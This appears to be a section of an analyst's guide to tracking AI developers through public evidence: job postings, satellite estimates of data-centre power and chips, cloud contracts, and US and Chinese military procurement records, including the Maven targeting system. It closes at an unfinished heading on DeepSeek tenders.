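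Companies sometimes advertise a role because the law requires it, and this is the easiest reason to overlook. EU data-protection law, for instance, requires a company to appoint a data protection officer if its core business involves regularly monitoring people on a large scale. If a start-up advertises for one after launching a mood-tracking product, the posting gives a scan about emotion inference a modest clue that the company monitors many people. It does not necessarily mean that the company has found a problem with the product. Checking whether a new legal duty took effect shortly before the posting appeared is quick and often worth doing.

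### Military sales, long-running agents and automated research

OpenAI and Anthropic each had 10 openings for government sales in March 2026. One of OpenAI's and two of Anthropic's were for national security customers. xAI was recruiting people in London and Dubai to sell to foreign governments. Such openings show that a company wants government business, but the job descriptions are unlikely to specify whether the customer will use the product to translate documents or to choose targets.

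Job postings can also miss a change of direction. Axios reports that early in 2026 Anthropic broke with the US Defense Department over the possible use of its technology for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Two open sales jobs gave no sign of this. On 21 August Anthropic advertised for a *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) to define which weapons work its models should support. The description covers a model that operates a weapons system or writes guidance code, and autonomous systems that attack targets without human authorisation. This list of the company's concerns is unusually frank, but it appeared months after the dispute became public.

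Postings about agents that work for long periods are common, which limits their value as a signal. Anthropic had a team in March building "ultra-realistic long-horizon settings" for training agents, and OpenAI was seeking researchers to train models through self-play and simulators. In June, five of the six Chinese companies advertised roles for coding or coding agents. An analyst can conclude that nearly every serious developer is working on long-running agents, but needs tests such as METR's to learn how long an agent can work without going wrong.

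Automated AI research is even harder to detect from job postings, because a developer can assign it to researchers it already employs. The 708-role count includes only seven research postings across OpenAI's ten named research teams. Its author thought that the teams might be full, that OpenAI might recruit researchers privately, or that it had moved on from research to products. If agents take over part of the research, the number of research openings could fall as the hazard grows, which would look the same as a hiring freeze. Total postings have not been informative so far. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) found no reduction in postings at American firms or industries that have adopted more AI, but it did not look at particular occupations such as researchers.

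### How noisy the counts are

Roughly one job posting in five never leads to a hire. JobMentis' *Ghost jobs* (2026) reports a rate of 18–22% per quarter from Greenhouse's own records, and the ABA Journal reports 17% from those records for the second quarter of 2025. *Ghost jobs* also cites Hunter Ng's study of 270,000 interview reviews, which found a rate of up to 21%. The rate was highest at employers with 1,001 to 5,000 people, a size range that fast-growing AI developers pass through.

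Other estimates vary because people count different things. Baynes, in *Ghost Jobs Are Haunting the U.S. Job Market*, found that one in seven listings had gone stale. Shibu (2025), in *'Ghost Job' Postings Could Be the Reason You're Not Getting Hired*, reports nearly one in three, based on a comparison of national statistics on openings and hires. Hotfix, using job-board data from the second quarter of 2026, puts the figure at 49.5% for data science and finds AI roles among the slowest to close. It suspects that some employers keep these postings up permanently in case a good candidate appears, but says its data do not prove this. Unfilled postings are not necessarily deceptive. SHRM, the American association for human-resources staff, quotes an expert who mainly blames old advertisements that nobody took down.

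An unfilled rate of one in five hardly matters for a cluster of postings. About three of OpenAI's 15 device openings would go unfilled, but the project would be just as visible. A single posting, such as OpenAI's one opening for a jobs platform, deserves more doubt. The rate also varies widely between employers. According to Entrepreneur's *'More Soul-Crushing Than Ever'*, about 15% of Greenhouse's clients regularly posted jobs that went unfilled, and half of that group's postings went unfilled in the second quarter of 2024. An analyst who has saved copies of a company's postings for a year can look for habits, such as a posting that never closes.

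One posting can also stand for many hires. Greenhouse's documentation for employers shows that its software can hold several openings under one job, but the public feed doesn't show how many. Hires per posting have roughly halved since 2019, according to JobMentis, so a company that advertises twice as many jobs as it did then may be hiring no faster.

Slower recruitment also inflates counts of open postings. The number open on a given day is roughly the number a company adds each day multiplied by the days each one stays up. Axios (2026) reports that filling a role takes almost 25% longer than before the pandemic, so a company that adds postings at the same rate as before would show almost 25% more openings.

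The data are patchier outside the United States. Using companies' own careers pages avoids the gaps in LinkedIn that distorted the Observatory's Chinese workforce figures, but it introduces other gaps. DeepSeek had only 47 postings, one of them in sales. Wu and colleagues left ByteDance and Alibaba out of their comparison of sales strategies because the parent companies may handle sales for the AI teams. Coding choices also matter more when postings omit information. The Chinese companies asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience if postings with no stated requirement count as zero, and 3.4 years if only explicit figures count. The American average is 5.5 years by either method.

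The largest gap may come from the choice of companies. Meituan, best known in China for food delivery, has built a language model with 560 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues mention it in a footnote, but a scan limited to their six companies would have missed it.

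## Measuring chips, data centres and cloud contracts

A data centre is a much bigger commitment than a job advertisement, which a company can post in an afternoon and delete the next day. A data centre with 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power (the power available to its computers) costs about $3.8 billion at the rate in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Roughly two-thirds of that pays for servers and networking, and few companies would spend this much on computers they did not expect to run.

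Large training runs require spending on chips and data centres or on cloud contracts. In 2024 Meta used 16,000 H100 chips to train Llama 3 405B, one of the largest known runs of its time, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A developer planning a much larger run needs chips, a building that can cool them and a power supply, which together take months or years to assemble. It also needs computing capacity for experiments beforehand. This is partly why Epoch AI treats data-centre construction as an early, concrete signal of how fast AI development can expand.

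AI data centres are also hard to hide. A standard rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips is a little over two metres tall and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. All of that power turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually sits on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it.

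### From bare land to running chips

The earliest traces of a data centre are mostly records of land purchases or leases, requests for power connections and permit applications. Air-quality permit applications are especially useful because they list the number and size of the diesel backup generators that nearly every data centre has. They may also include blueprints, the planned number of buildings and the owner's name.

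The later signs of a new data centre are visible in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives the usual order of construction as land clearing, planning of the halls, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling and substations, and finally commissioning. The order can vary, and at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, a substation was standing in 2022, about two years before anyone cleared the land for the first buildings.

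Epoch AI's database has a page with dated observations for each site. The construction times below come from the pages for *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Huawei Horinger*, *Google Omaha* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*.

| Site | Land clearing begins | First building operational | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 |
| Horinger, China | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 |
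| Omaha, Nebraska | November 2021 | April 2024 | 28 |
| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 |

Data centres take longer to reach larger power milestones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt (1,000 MW) of total power. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site near Memphis.

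How much warning an analyst gets depends on which sign of construction they notice. At Abilene, the land was cleared 16 months before the first building was running, while chillers were seen in place in late June 2025, only three months before. A finished roof comes between these two signs. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it allows 150 days from the roof to first operation for fitting out the interior and installing racks. Publication adds little delay, since free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites arrive about every three days, clouds permitting, but they are too coarse for counting fans.

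These times end when the power comes on, and a developer still has to train, test and release a model after that, so the usable lead time before deployment is longer, provided the analyst knows what the building is for. This can be hard to tell early on, because a cleared field looks much the same whether it will hold a data centre or a warehouse. Epoch AI finds many of its sites through news reports, company announcements and other databases. The Federation's study, whose author had worked on Epoch AI's database, expresses doubt that analysts can reliably find even very large data centres from images unless they already know roughly where to look.

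Early sightings can also mislead, because a site that would break the record for computing capacity at a single site when its builders clear the land may be unremarkable when it opens. That record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, it grows almost fivefold in the 16 months that Abilene's first building took.

### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

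After locating a site, Epoch AI looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which in combination distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. It then counts the cooling units and their fans, and measures the fans where it can. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, turns these observations into a cooling capacity for each unit. The next step is:

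*IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The overhead allows for the heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling also has to remove. Epoch AI then estimates what the whole site can draw:

*total facility power = IT power × peak PUE*

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power used by a whole data centre divided by the power used by its computers (IT power). Epoch AI's default peak PUE is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. Companies do not always make clear whether they are quoting IT power or power for the whole facility. At a PUE of 1.4, a "one-gigawatt" site has 1,000 MW for its computers if the company means IT power, but only about 714 MW if it means the whole facility.

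Working out the number of chips requires knowing their type. Epoch AI often has to infer it from estimates of what the owner had bought about three months earlier, which allows time for installation. Then:

*number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)*

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the remaining computing equipment in the building. The last step converts the chips into a common unit:

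*H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)*

The divisor is the peak speed of one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. In its data sheets, Nvidia normally lists twice the speed that applies to most uses, because it assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips part of the calculation, so Epoch AI halves the figure. Product names can also mislead. A GB200 "superchip" contains two processors, but in Epoch AI's experience, people in the industry who write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 processors. Misreading either the speed or the number of processors would make an estimate wrong by a factor of two.

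If Epoch AI already knows the number of chips, it can work backwards:

*IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead*

It trusts this calculation more than the one from cooling, but can use it less often because companies don't usually publish chip counts.

### Checking the cooling model at Omaha

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these measurements, Epoch AI's model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW.

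A permit document provides a separate figure, 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, and each ton removes 4,396 watts of heat:

*144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons*

*48,160 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW*

The two results differ by about 0.6%, which is very close for a measurement from orbit. But the check covers only the step from fans to cooling capacity. The cooling overhead should lie between 1 and the peak PUE, so with Google's default of 1.2, applying the formula directly to the towers would give between 175 and 210 MW of IT power. That is more than twice the 79 MW per building in Epoch AI's entry for Omaha. Google may have installed spare towers, or may run them well below their rated capacity.

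### From 100 MW to a training run

Suppose an analyst knows that a new building has 100 MW of IT power and wants to estimate how large a model its owner could train there in 90 days. The calculation below uses Epoch AI's figures for the GB200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It assumes that the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, since Epoch AI does not model that share.

| Quantity | Assumption | Result |
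|---|---|---|
| Chips | Each needs 2,090 watts of IT power, overheads included | 47,800 |
| H100-equivalents | Each chip counts as 2.53 H100s | 121,000 |
| Peak speed | All work is in 8-bit arithmetic | 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Maximum in 90 days | Every chip works on one run for 7.78 million seconds | 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations |
| Total for the run | The chips achieve 40% of peak speed | 7.5 × 10²⁶ operations |

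Epoch AI puts the first building at Abilene at 103 MW, about 50,000 GB200s and 127,000 H100-equivalents, which is very close to the first two rows. This agreement shows that the arithmetic is right, but it isn't independent evidence because both calculations use similar specifications.

Changing the last assumption has a moderate effect on the total, which is 5.6 × 10²⁶ operations at 30% of peak speed and 9.3 × 10²⁶ at 50%. Using 16-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the total, as would reserving half of the chips for customers. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The run in the table is about 75 times that size, and with only a tenth of the chips it would still be about seven times the threshold.

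The type of chip matters far more. 100 MW supports about 48,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger and about 124,000 at Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 3.6 million H100-equivalents from 1,400 MW, or about 259,000 per 100 MW, at a site still under construction near Abilene. An analyst who measured the power perfectly but guessed the wrong chip could therefore misestimate computing capacity by a factor of five.

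### Where the estimates go wrong

Epoch AI's analysis suggests that its estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW, with about a one-in-five chance that the true value lies outside it. Where Epoch AI had reference values, the cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of them. This comparison slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Estimates based on product specifications alone could be wrong by up to a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the owner runs the equipment.

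Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power per building at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, including direct reports and its own models of the cooling and the chips. It chose 147 MW, near the bottom of the range. In September 2026 Oracle said the six buildings it had delivered represented 618 MW, or 103 MW each. That fits 147 MW if Oracle was quoting IT power and the PUE (the ratio of total facility power to IT power) is about 1.4.

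Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for evaporative cooling towers and estimated one building's power use at 1.5 gigawatts. It caught the error because the building was far too small to use that much, and it now estimates 369 megawatts. It might not have noticed a misidentification that inflated the estimate by half instead of a factor of four.

The method does not work for some buildings, such as Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a building holds, what type they are and how much power they use. The Federation's study accepts that satellite images don't show the inside of a building, but defends them as a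 way to verify construction and make broad estimates of capacity. Evidence since then favours the Federation's view on estimating power, though Heim and Pilz's doubts about counting and identifying chips remain reasonable.

Images are particularly good for checking announcements and permits. In April 2025 the builder Khazna announced that the "steel structures" of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. According to the Federation's study, an image taken 18 days before the announcement showed unfinished foundations, and the visible metal framework was only nearing completion in August. Khazna might have meant something else by the phrase, but it also delayed its target for finishing the site from 2025 to December 2026. Permits can also understate what is on a site. At xAI's first Memphis site the permits covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs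 in spring 2025 showed 35.

Sites have tended to open later than forecast. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the first phase in Wisconsin to be running in March 2026, but it started on 16 April. Epoch AI also expected Abilene to pass one gigawatt of facility power in July 2026, which takes seven buildings at 147 MW each, and now estimates that the last two opened around 1 November. It expected Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, to be on the borderline of one gigawatt by March. In July, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* put the IT power there at 636 MW, which would be less than a gigawatt even with 50% added for overhead. Epoch AI also notes that plans can change after building starts, as when OpenAI withdrew from an expansion at Abilene.

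The biggest gap is in coverage. The database began with 13 American sites and now has nearly 100, but on 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it contained only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and warns that many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. On the assumptions in the table, even a single 50 MW site would be enough for a run of about 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations, so a developer missing from the database may still have plenty of computing power.

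### Huawei's site at Horinger

The method does not depend entirely on American regulatory filings. Epoch AI lists such filings among its sources for Abilene but not for Horinger, a Huawei site near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. For Horinger, it relied on images, its cooling model, company disclosures and estimates of which chips were available.

Builders started clearing three zones in October 2023, after an official ceremony. Only two later gained as much cooling as AI chips need, so Epoch AI leaves out the third. Epoch AI judged when a building had started running by looking for coloured smears on its cooling fans in satellite images. Many satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves a smear. On this evidence, Building 1 was running by June 2025.

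A single clue isn't enough to show that a building is operating. Building 4 had its cooling towers by March 2026, but a crane still stood over it and no vapour was rising above it, unlike at Building 1. Epoch AI did not count it as operational until May, when an image showed moving fans and cars parked in front. Building 5 followed in August, bringing the site to 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

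Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the database by computing capacity, has 946 MW of power and 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's Ascend chips do much less calculation per watt than Nvidia's. Comparing the two sites by power alone would overstate Horinger's relative computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half.

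Even 7% may be too high, because H100-equivalents measure theoretical peak speed, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes significant uncertainty about whether Chinese chips perform as specified. With the same 40% assumption as before, Horinger could carry out about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. But the job postings that Wu and colleagues studied suggested that Chinese developers rarely use domestic chips for the main training of large models, so 40% is harder to justify for Horinger than for Abilene.

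The forecasts for Horinger are based on thinner evidence. A local government announcement mentioned a completion filing for Building 2 in September 2026, and Epoch AI added three months for installing servers. For Building 6, it multiplied a reported capacity of 100,000 chips by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone. It estimated an opening date of 17 February 2028 from how long earlier buildings had taken, which is too rough a method to support such a precise date.

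Estimates also change after publication. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the entry for Horinger gave 184 MW and 89,000 H100-equivalents until 6 November 2026, when Epoch AI also cut the projected capacity from 168,000 to 141,000. Someone who built a trend from figures copied at different times could mistake a correction for a real change in capacity.

### What cloud contracts add

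A contract can transfer computing capacity from one developer to another without any physical change that a satellite image would show. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, $1.25 billion a month to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, almost a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate of Anthropic's entire capacity at the end of 2025 (1.19 million).

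Contracts often give a price but not the number of chips, which is hard to infer from the price. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, presumably Blackwells, or about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. The start-up Reflection AI has a deal with SpaceX for $150 million a month, which would rent about 46,000 H100-equivalents at Google's rate. At $1.34 an hour, Epoch AI's estimate of what Meta was paying under long contracts at the end of 2025, it would rent more than three times as many.

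Over a whole company, money and power can serve as checks on each other. OpenAI disclosed about 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, from which Epoch AI derives 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Starting from reported cloud spending instead gives 1.64 million, a close match. For Anthropic the two kinds of evidence disagree. A leaked OpenAI memo credited Anthropic with about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or rented cheaper chips. OpenAI also had a motive to shade its estimate of a rival. (Companies' accounts sometimes disclose commitments to buy capacity too.)

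### Who uses the chips, and for what

Several companies may be involved between the landowner and the model developer, and it can be uncertain who owns and uses the chips. For example, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which covers another site in Inner Mongolia, lists ByteDance only as "possibly" the owner and user.

| Site | Builder or operator | Owner of the chips | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Crusoe | Oracle | OpenAI |
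| Fairwater Atlanta | QTS | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) |
| Google Omaha | Google | Google | Google DeepMind (speculative) |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | VNET | ByteDance (possibly) | ByteDance (possibly) |

Epoch AI names Huawei as the owner of the Horinger data centre but names no user. DeepSeek has advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia, where Horinger is located, but this is very weak evidence that DeepSeek uses the site, because the region covers more than a million square kilometres.

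Cloud companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about their tenants, and the tenants may not want rivals to know how much they rent. Even when a tenant's name is known, it doesn't show how much of the site the tenant uses. It is also hard to tell how companies that own their chips divide them internally. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had 46% of Google's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 32% to 67%. Its estimate for Meta's AI laboratory is 52% of Meta's capacity, with an interval from 33% to 81%, and rests on an assumption it calls "pretty rough". Meta uses much of the rest to recommend posts and advertisements.

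Finally, counting a company's chips does not establish what it uses them for. About half of OpenAI's 2025 spending on computing went to research and development, and the rest went mainly to running models for customers. The same chips can do both, and a company can switch them from one to the other without altering the building. Even at a site built for training, a company may never use all the chips in a single run. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 and said it would train frontier models there, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000.

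### Chinese customers in foreign data centres

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which American export controls do little to prevent, and all of these unknowns affect estimates of how many. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have remote access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, within a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than the 904,000 it attributes to chips made by Chinese companies. The estimate comes from a simulation that draws thousands of random values from a plausible range for each known project, the largest of which is a cluster for ByteDance and Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. The simulation then multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered projects. ChinaTalk calls this part of its work "the mother of all uncertainties", and the multiplier is little better than a guess.

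Satellite images can help an analyst measure a data centre, for example by counting its chillers, but they don't show where its customers are. This limit applies to DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, the fifth largest site in Epoch AI's database by IT power, at 473 MW. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule that would make cloud providers verify their customers' identities, and ChinaTalk argues that the government needs this rule or a similar one.

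ChinaTalk estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production. A colleague separately estimated how much capacity Chinese models would need and reached nearly the same number. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the first estimate's 90% interval runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million, and two rough estimates can easily be close by luck.

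ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use the foreign capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems wrong for a run inside a single data centre, where the links between the chips matter and the distance to the engineers hardly does. A reader's comment on the article made a similar objection and suggested that Chinese rules on exporting user data are the bigger obstacle. Whether Chinese companies can use this capacity for large runs determines whether a million H100-equivalents belong in an estimate of which Chinese developers could train a very large model.

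### From capacity to hazard

Capacity is most useful for setting an upper limit on how much computation a company could have done. On the assumptions used for the 100 MW building, a company with 5,000 H100-equivalents could carry out about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, so an analyst could dismiss a rumour that it had just finished a run 20 times larger. The estimate has to cover everything the company can use, including rented chips and sites linked by fast networks, so an undiscovered cloud contract can make the limit too low. A longer run raises the limit in proportion. The limit does not apply to the resulting model's capability, because better methods get more capability from the same number of operations.

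The limit is much less useful for the largest developers, since they can all afford enormous runs. Automated research and a chatbot need the same kind of data centre, so a new building at Abilene should raise an analyst's estimate of the scale of OpenAI's next model far more than their estimate of the probability that the company is automating its research. To estimate that probability, the analyst needs evidence of how OpenAI divides the chips between research and customers, which can't be inferred from cooling equipment.

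Computing capacity doesn't show how safely a developer works. Two developers could train models of the same size in identical buildings, with the same permits, roofs and chillers, while one tests for dangerous abilities throughout and the other releases its model as soon as it is ready. An analyst can, however, use evidence about the buildings to estimate the date by which testing should have started. If a developer's first building is due to open in five months and a large training run would take three more, outside evaluators have about eight months to ask for access and prepare their tests.

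## Searching government tenders and contracts

A government purchase, unlike a data centre, often comes with a stated purpose, because a public buyer has to tell suppliers what it wants. In November 2024, for instance, China's military published a tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together for threats and clear explosives. Reuters described the tender in a 2025 investigation that The Jerusalem Post republished, but could not establish whether anyone supplied the dogs.

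### From a first enquiry to a system in use

Public purchases usually go through the stages below, although a buyer can skip some of them if the purchase is small, urgent or secret.

| Stage | What the buyer publishes | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | A problem and some questions for suppliers | Interest, often without a budget |
| Tender | Technical requirements and a deadline | An intention to buy something that may not exist yet |
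| Award | The supplier, a short description and usually a price | A purchase, but not delivery |
| Modification | A new price, end date or task | The buyer wants more, or something different |
| Use | Usually nothing, though press releases and training notices may mention the system | Somebody is using it, well or badly |

A tender normally appears before a product is in use because the buyer does not have it yet. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) found that many PLA requests gave the supplier only three to six months to finish the work. If choosing a supplier takes another two months, an analyst who reads the tender on the day it appears has five to eight months of lead time, while one who waits for the award has three to six.

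An award notice can come after use has begun, because agencies often try out an early version under a smaller agreement. The US military's Maven Smart System combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and other data into one picture of the battlefield, and helps staff find targets. The Army awarded the software company Palantir a five-year Maven contract at the end of May 2024, but Thropp (2024) quotes a Kentucky National Guard release from late February that already described Maven scanning for enemy systems. The award notice therefore came at least three months after Maven was first used.

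Publication adds a further delay in the United States. The Pentagon announces contracts worth $7.5 million or more on the day it signs them, but it withholds detailed data on its purchases from the public spending databases for 90 days.

### Following Maven through American records

Names of programmes and suppliers, which an analyst can collect from budget documents and the trade press, make better search terms than descriptions of the technology. A search of USAspending, the federal spending database, for "artificial intelligence" or "target recognition" could easily miss the contract for Maven, a military targeting aid. HigherGov, a company that republishes federal contract data, lists it under general research codes with the title "Maven Smart System (MSS) Production Follow-On Contract".

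The next step is to remove routine software purchases. Palantir sells data tools to many agencies, so its name alone is a poor filter, and it helps to check who will use each product. *Palantir Wins $480 Million Army Contract For Maven AI Technology* (Chowdhry, 2024) reports that the first Maven order, worth $153 million, was for the Joint Staff and certain combatant commands. Combatant commands run military operations, so the order was clearly more than a routine software purchase.

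The technical requirement is often the most useful part of a tender, but the public notice for Maven hardly has one. According to AFCEA's *Army Contracts Artificial Intelligence Targeting System*, the Army left the work locations and funding to be settled with each order. The National Guard's press release gave a much better description of what the software did than the contract notice.

The recipient's name also needs checking. The Army's contract is with a subsidiary, Palantir USG, so an exact search for the parent company, Palantir Technologies, might not find it.

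The last step is to date first use from other evidence, such as the Guard's release. The contract record offers hints as well. "Follow-on" in the title implies an earlier version, and AFCEA reports that the Army received only one bid, which is what one would expect if the military already depended on the product. (HigherGov's record describes the award as both "sole source" and "full & open", so a single field in such a database is weak evidence about competition.)

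### What outsiders could have known about Claude

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped the American military strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report reprinted by The News International as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude, which Defense One (2026) describes as one part of the larger system.

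By then, purchasing records had shown for 21 months that the military was buying an AI targeting aid on a large scale. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling from $480 million to $1.275 billion, a strong sign that commanders wanted more of it. The records also connected Anthropic with the Pentagon. George Washington University's *Anthropic's Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026) reports that Anthropic won a $200 million contract in July 2025 to develop national security capabilities. The contract was better evidence of this connection than the company's job postings for government sales, because it named a buyer.

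The records did not show that Claude ran inside Maven. The Pentagon bought Maven from Palantir, and a company that licenses software to the main contractor may never appear in the public record. The closest clue was a separate $33 million agreement, also reported by Chowdhry, for Palantir to bring other vendors' products into the data environment it operates for the government. The agreement was a reason to ask whose products they were, but the announcement did not name any.

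A more useful source was a November 2024 press release in which Anthropic and Palantir announced that American defence and intelligence agencies would be able to use Claude through Palantir's platform. An analyst who read this alongside the $33 million agreement could reasonably have suspected that Claude would be used in Maven, but could not have confirmed it. Even on 3 March 2026, with the war under way, The Soufan Center (2026) called it only "likely" that the military was using Claude within Maven, based on Claude's earlier use in Venezuela and Palantir's links with the Pentagon.

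Use may have begun before the July 2025 contract. Defense One reports a Defense Department programmer's remark, made soon after the war started, that the department had expanded its use of a Claude-based system "over the past year". An analyst using only contract records would have had good warning of Maven's use in a major war, but would have missed that a general-purpose chatbot would help select targets.

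Classification can hide large contracts as well as subcontractors. In August 2022, Tech Inquiry found that USAspending listed $92.3 million of federal contracts for Amazon over several years, while the Government Accountability Office, which reviews disputes over federal contracts, had published a summary of a single Amazon contract with a ceiling of $10 billion. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a ceiling is the most that an agency may spend and the $92.3 million was money already committed. But so large a difference would be hard to explain without secret spending. The summary exists because a rival challenged the award, so bid protests are worth searching when a contract database has nothing.

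The contract records were least helpful for assessing harm. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports critics' claims that overreliance on AI caused targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths. Whether the critics are right depends on how carefully people checked Maven's suggestions, and prices and delivery dates could not have shown that.

### How Georgetown searches Chinese military purchases

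The best-developed method for reading Chinese records comes from Georgetown's CSET. Its *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) started with more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. The researchers picked out 343 contracts for AI-related equipment and sorted them by hand into seven categories of use. They then checked their sorting with an AI research assistant, according to a CSET newsletter.

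CSET found that about 1.9% of the public PLA contracts awarded from April to November 2020 involved AI or autonomy. The PLA seemed most interested in intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition for autonomous vehicles. Of the seven uses in the study, it bought command and control and automated targeting software least often. Only 8% of the 273 suppliers appeared on American export-control or sanctions lists.

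McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, automated much of this work:

1. They searched PLA notices for a long list of Chinese terms, such as "face recognition", "swarm" and "large model".
2. They compared each project title with two more lists, one of words that suggest AI and one of words that suggest something else, such as "hospital" and "canteen".
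3. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged each notice separately against a written definition of "AI-related".
4. They accepted the result if the keywords and the model agreed. If not, a person read the notice and decided.

The second step is crude. The words that suggest AI include "software", "server" and "data", so the keywords would let through many routine purchases, which the language model had to filter out. The words that rule AI out include "monitoring" and "equipment", which could easily appear in the title of a surveillance tender. A person would then see that tender only if the model's classification differed from the keyword result. Search terms also go out of date. The first list includes PanGu, Huawei's AI model, but not DeepSeek, which would be an obvious omission in a search of tenders from 2025.

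McFaul and colleagues used company websites and business registrations to link suppliers to their owners, and credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent. This reduced the 439 suppliers with at least two contracts to 338. They warn that company ownership in China is often opaque and that many apparently private companies almost certainly have informal ties to the state.

The final dataset contained 2,857 award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. State-owned companies and research institutions with defence ties made up 11 of the top 15 suppliers. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies had started after 2010. An analyst who watched only China's well-known arms makers would have missed most of the repeat winners.

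The number of notices for May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. McFaul and colleagues report this as a 16% increase, but their counts give 20%. Either is a modest rise for a period in which language models improved quickly.

The 2,090 notices that disclose a value add up to only $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. Maven's contract ceiling alone is more than twice that total. China's largest military AI projects are presumably in non-public records. McFaul and colleagues point out that a company that does well on a public contract can gain access to private, invitation-only ones. A small public award could therefore be the last public record of a supplier's much larger work.

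Award notices identify sellers but contain little about the products. Probasco and colleagues looked for those details in more than 9,000 PLA requests from the same two years. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a deepfake system with a library of source material in at least ten languages, and many were for help finding submarines from sonar data. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues interpret the small budgets and short deadlines as signs of experiments from which the PLA doesn't expect too much. They could not tell whether any of the requests led to a working system.

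### Tenders that name DeepSeek

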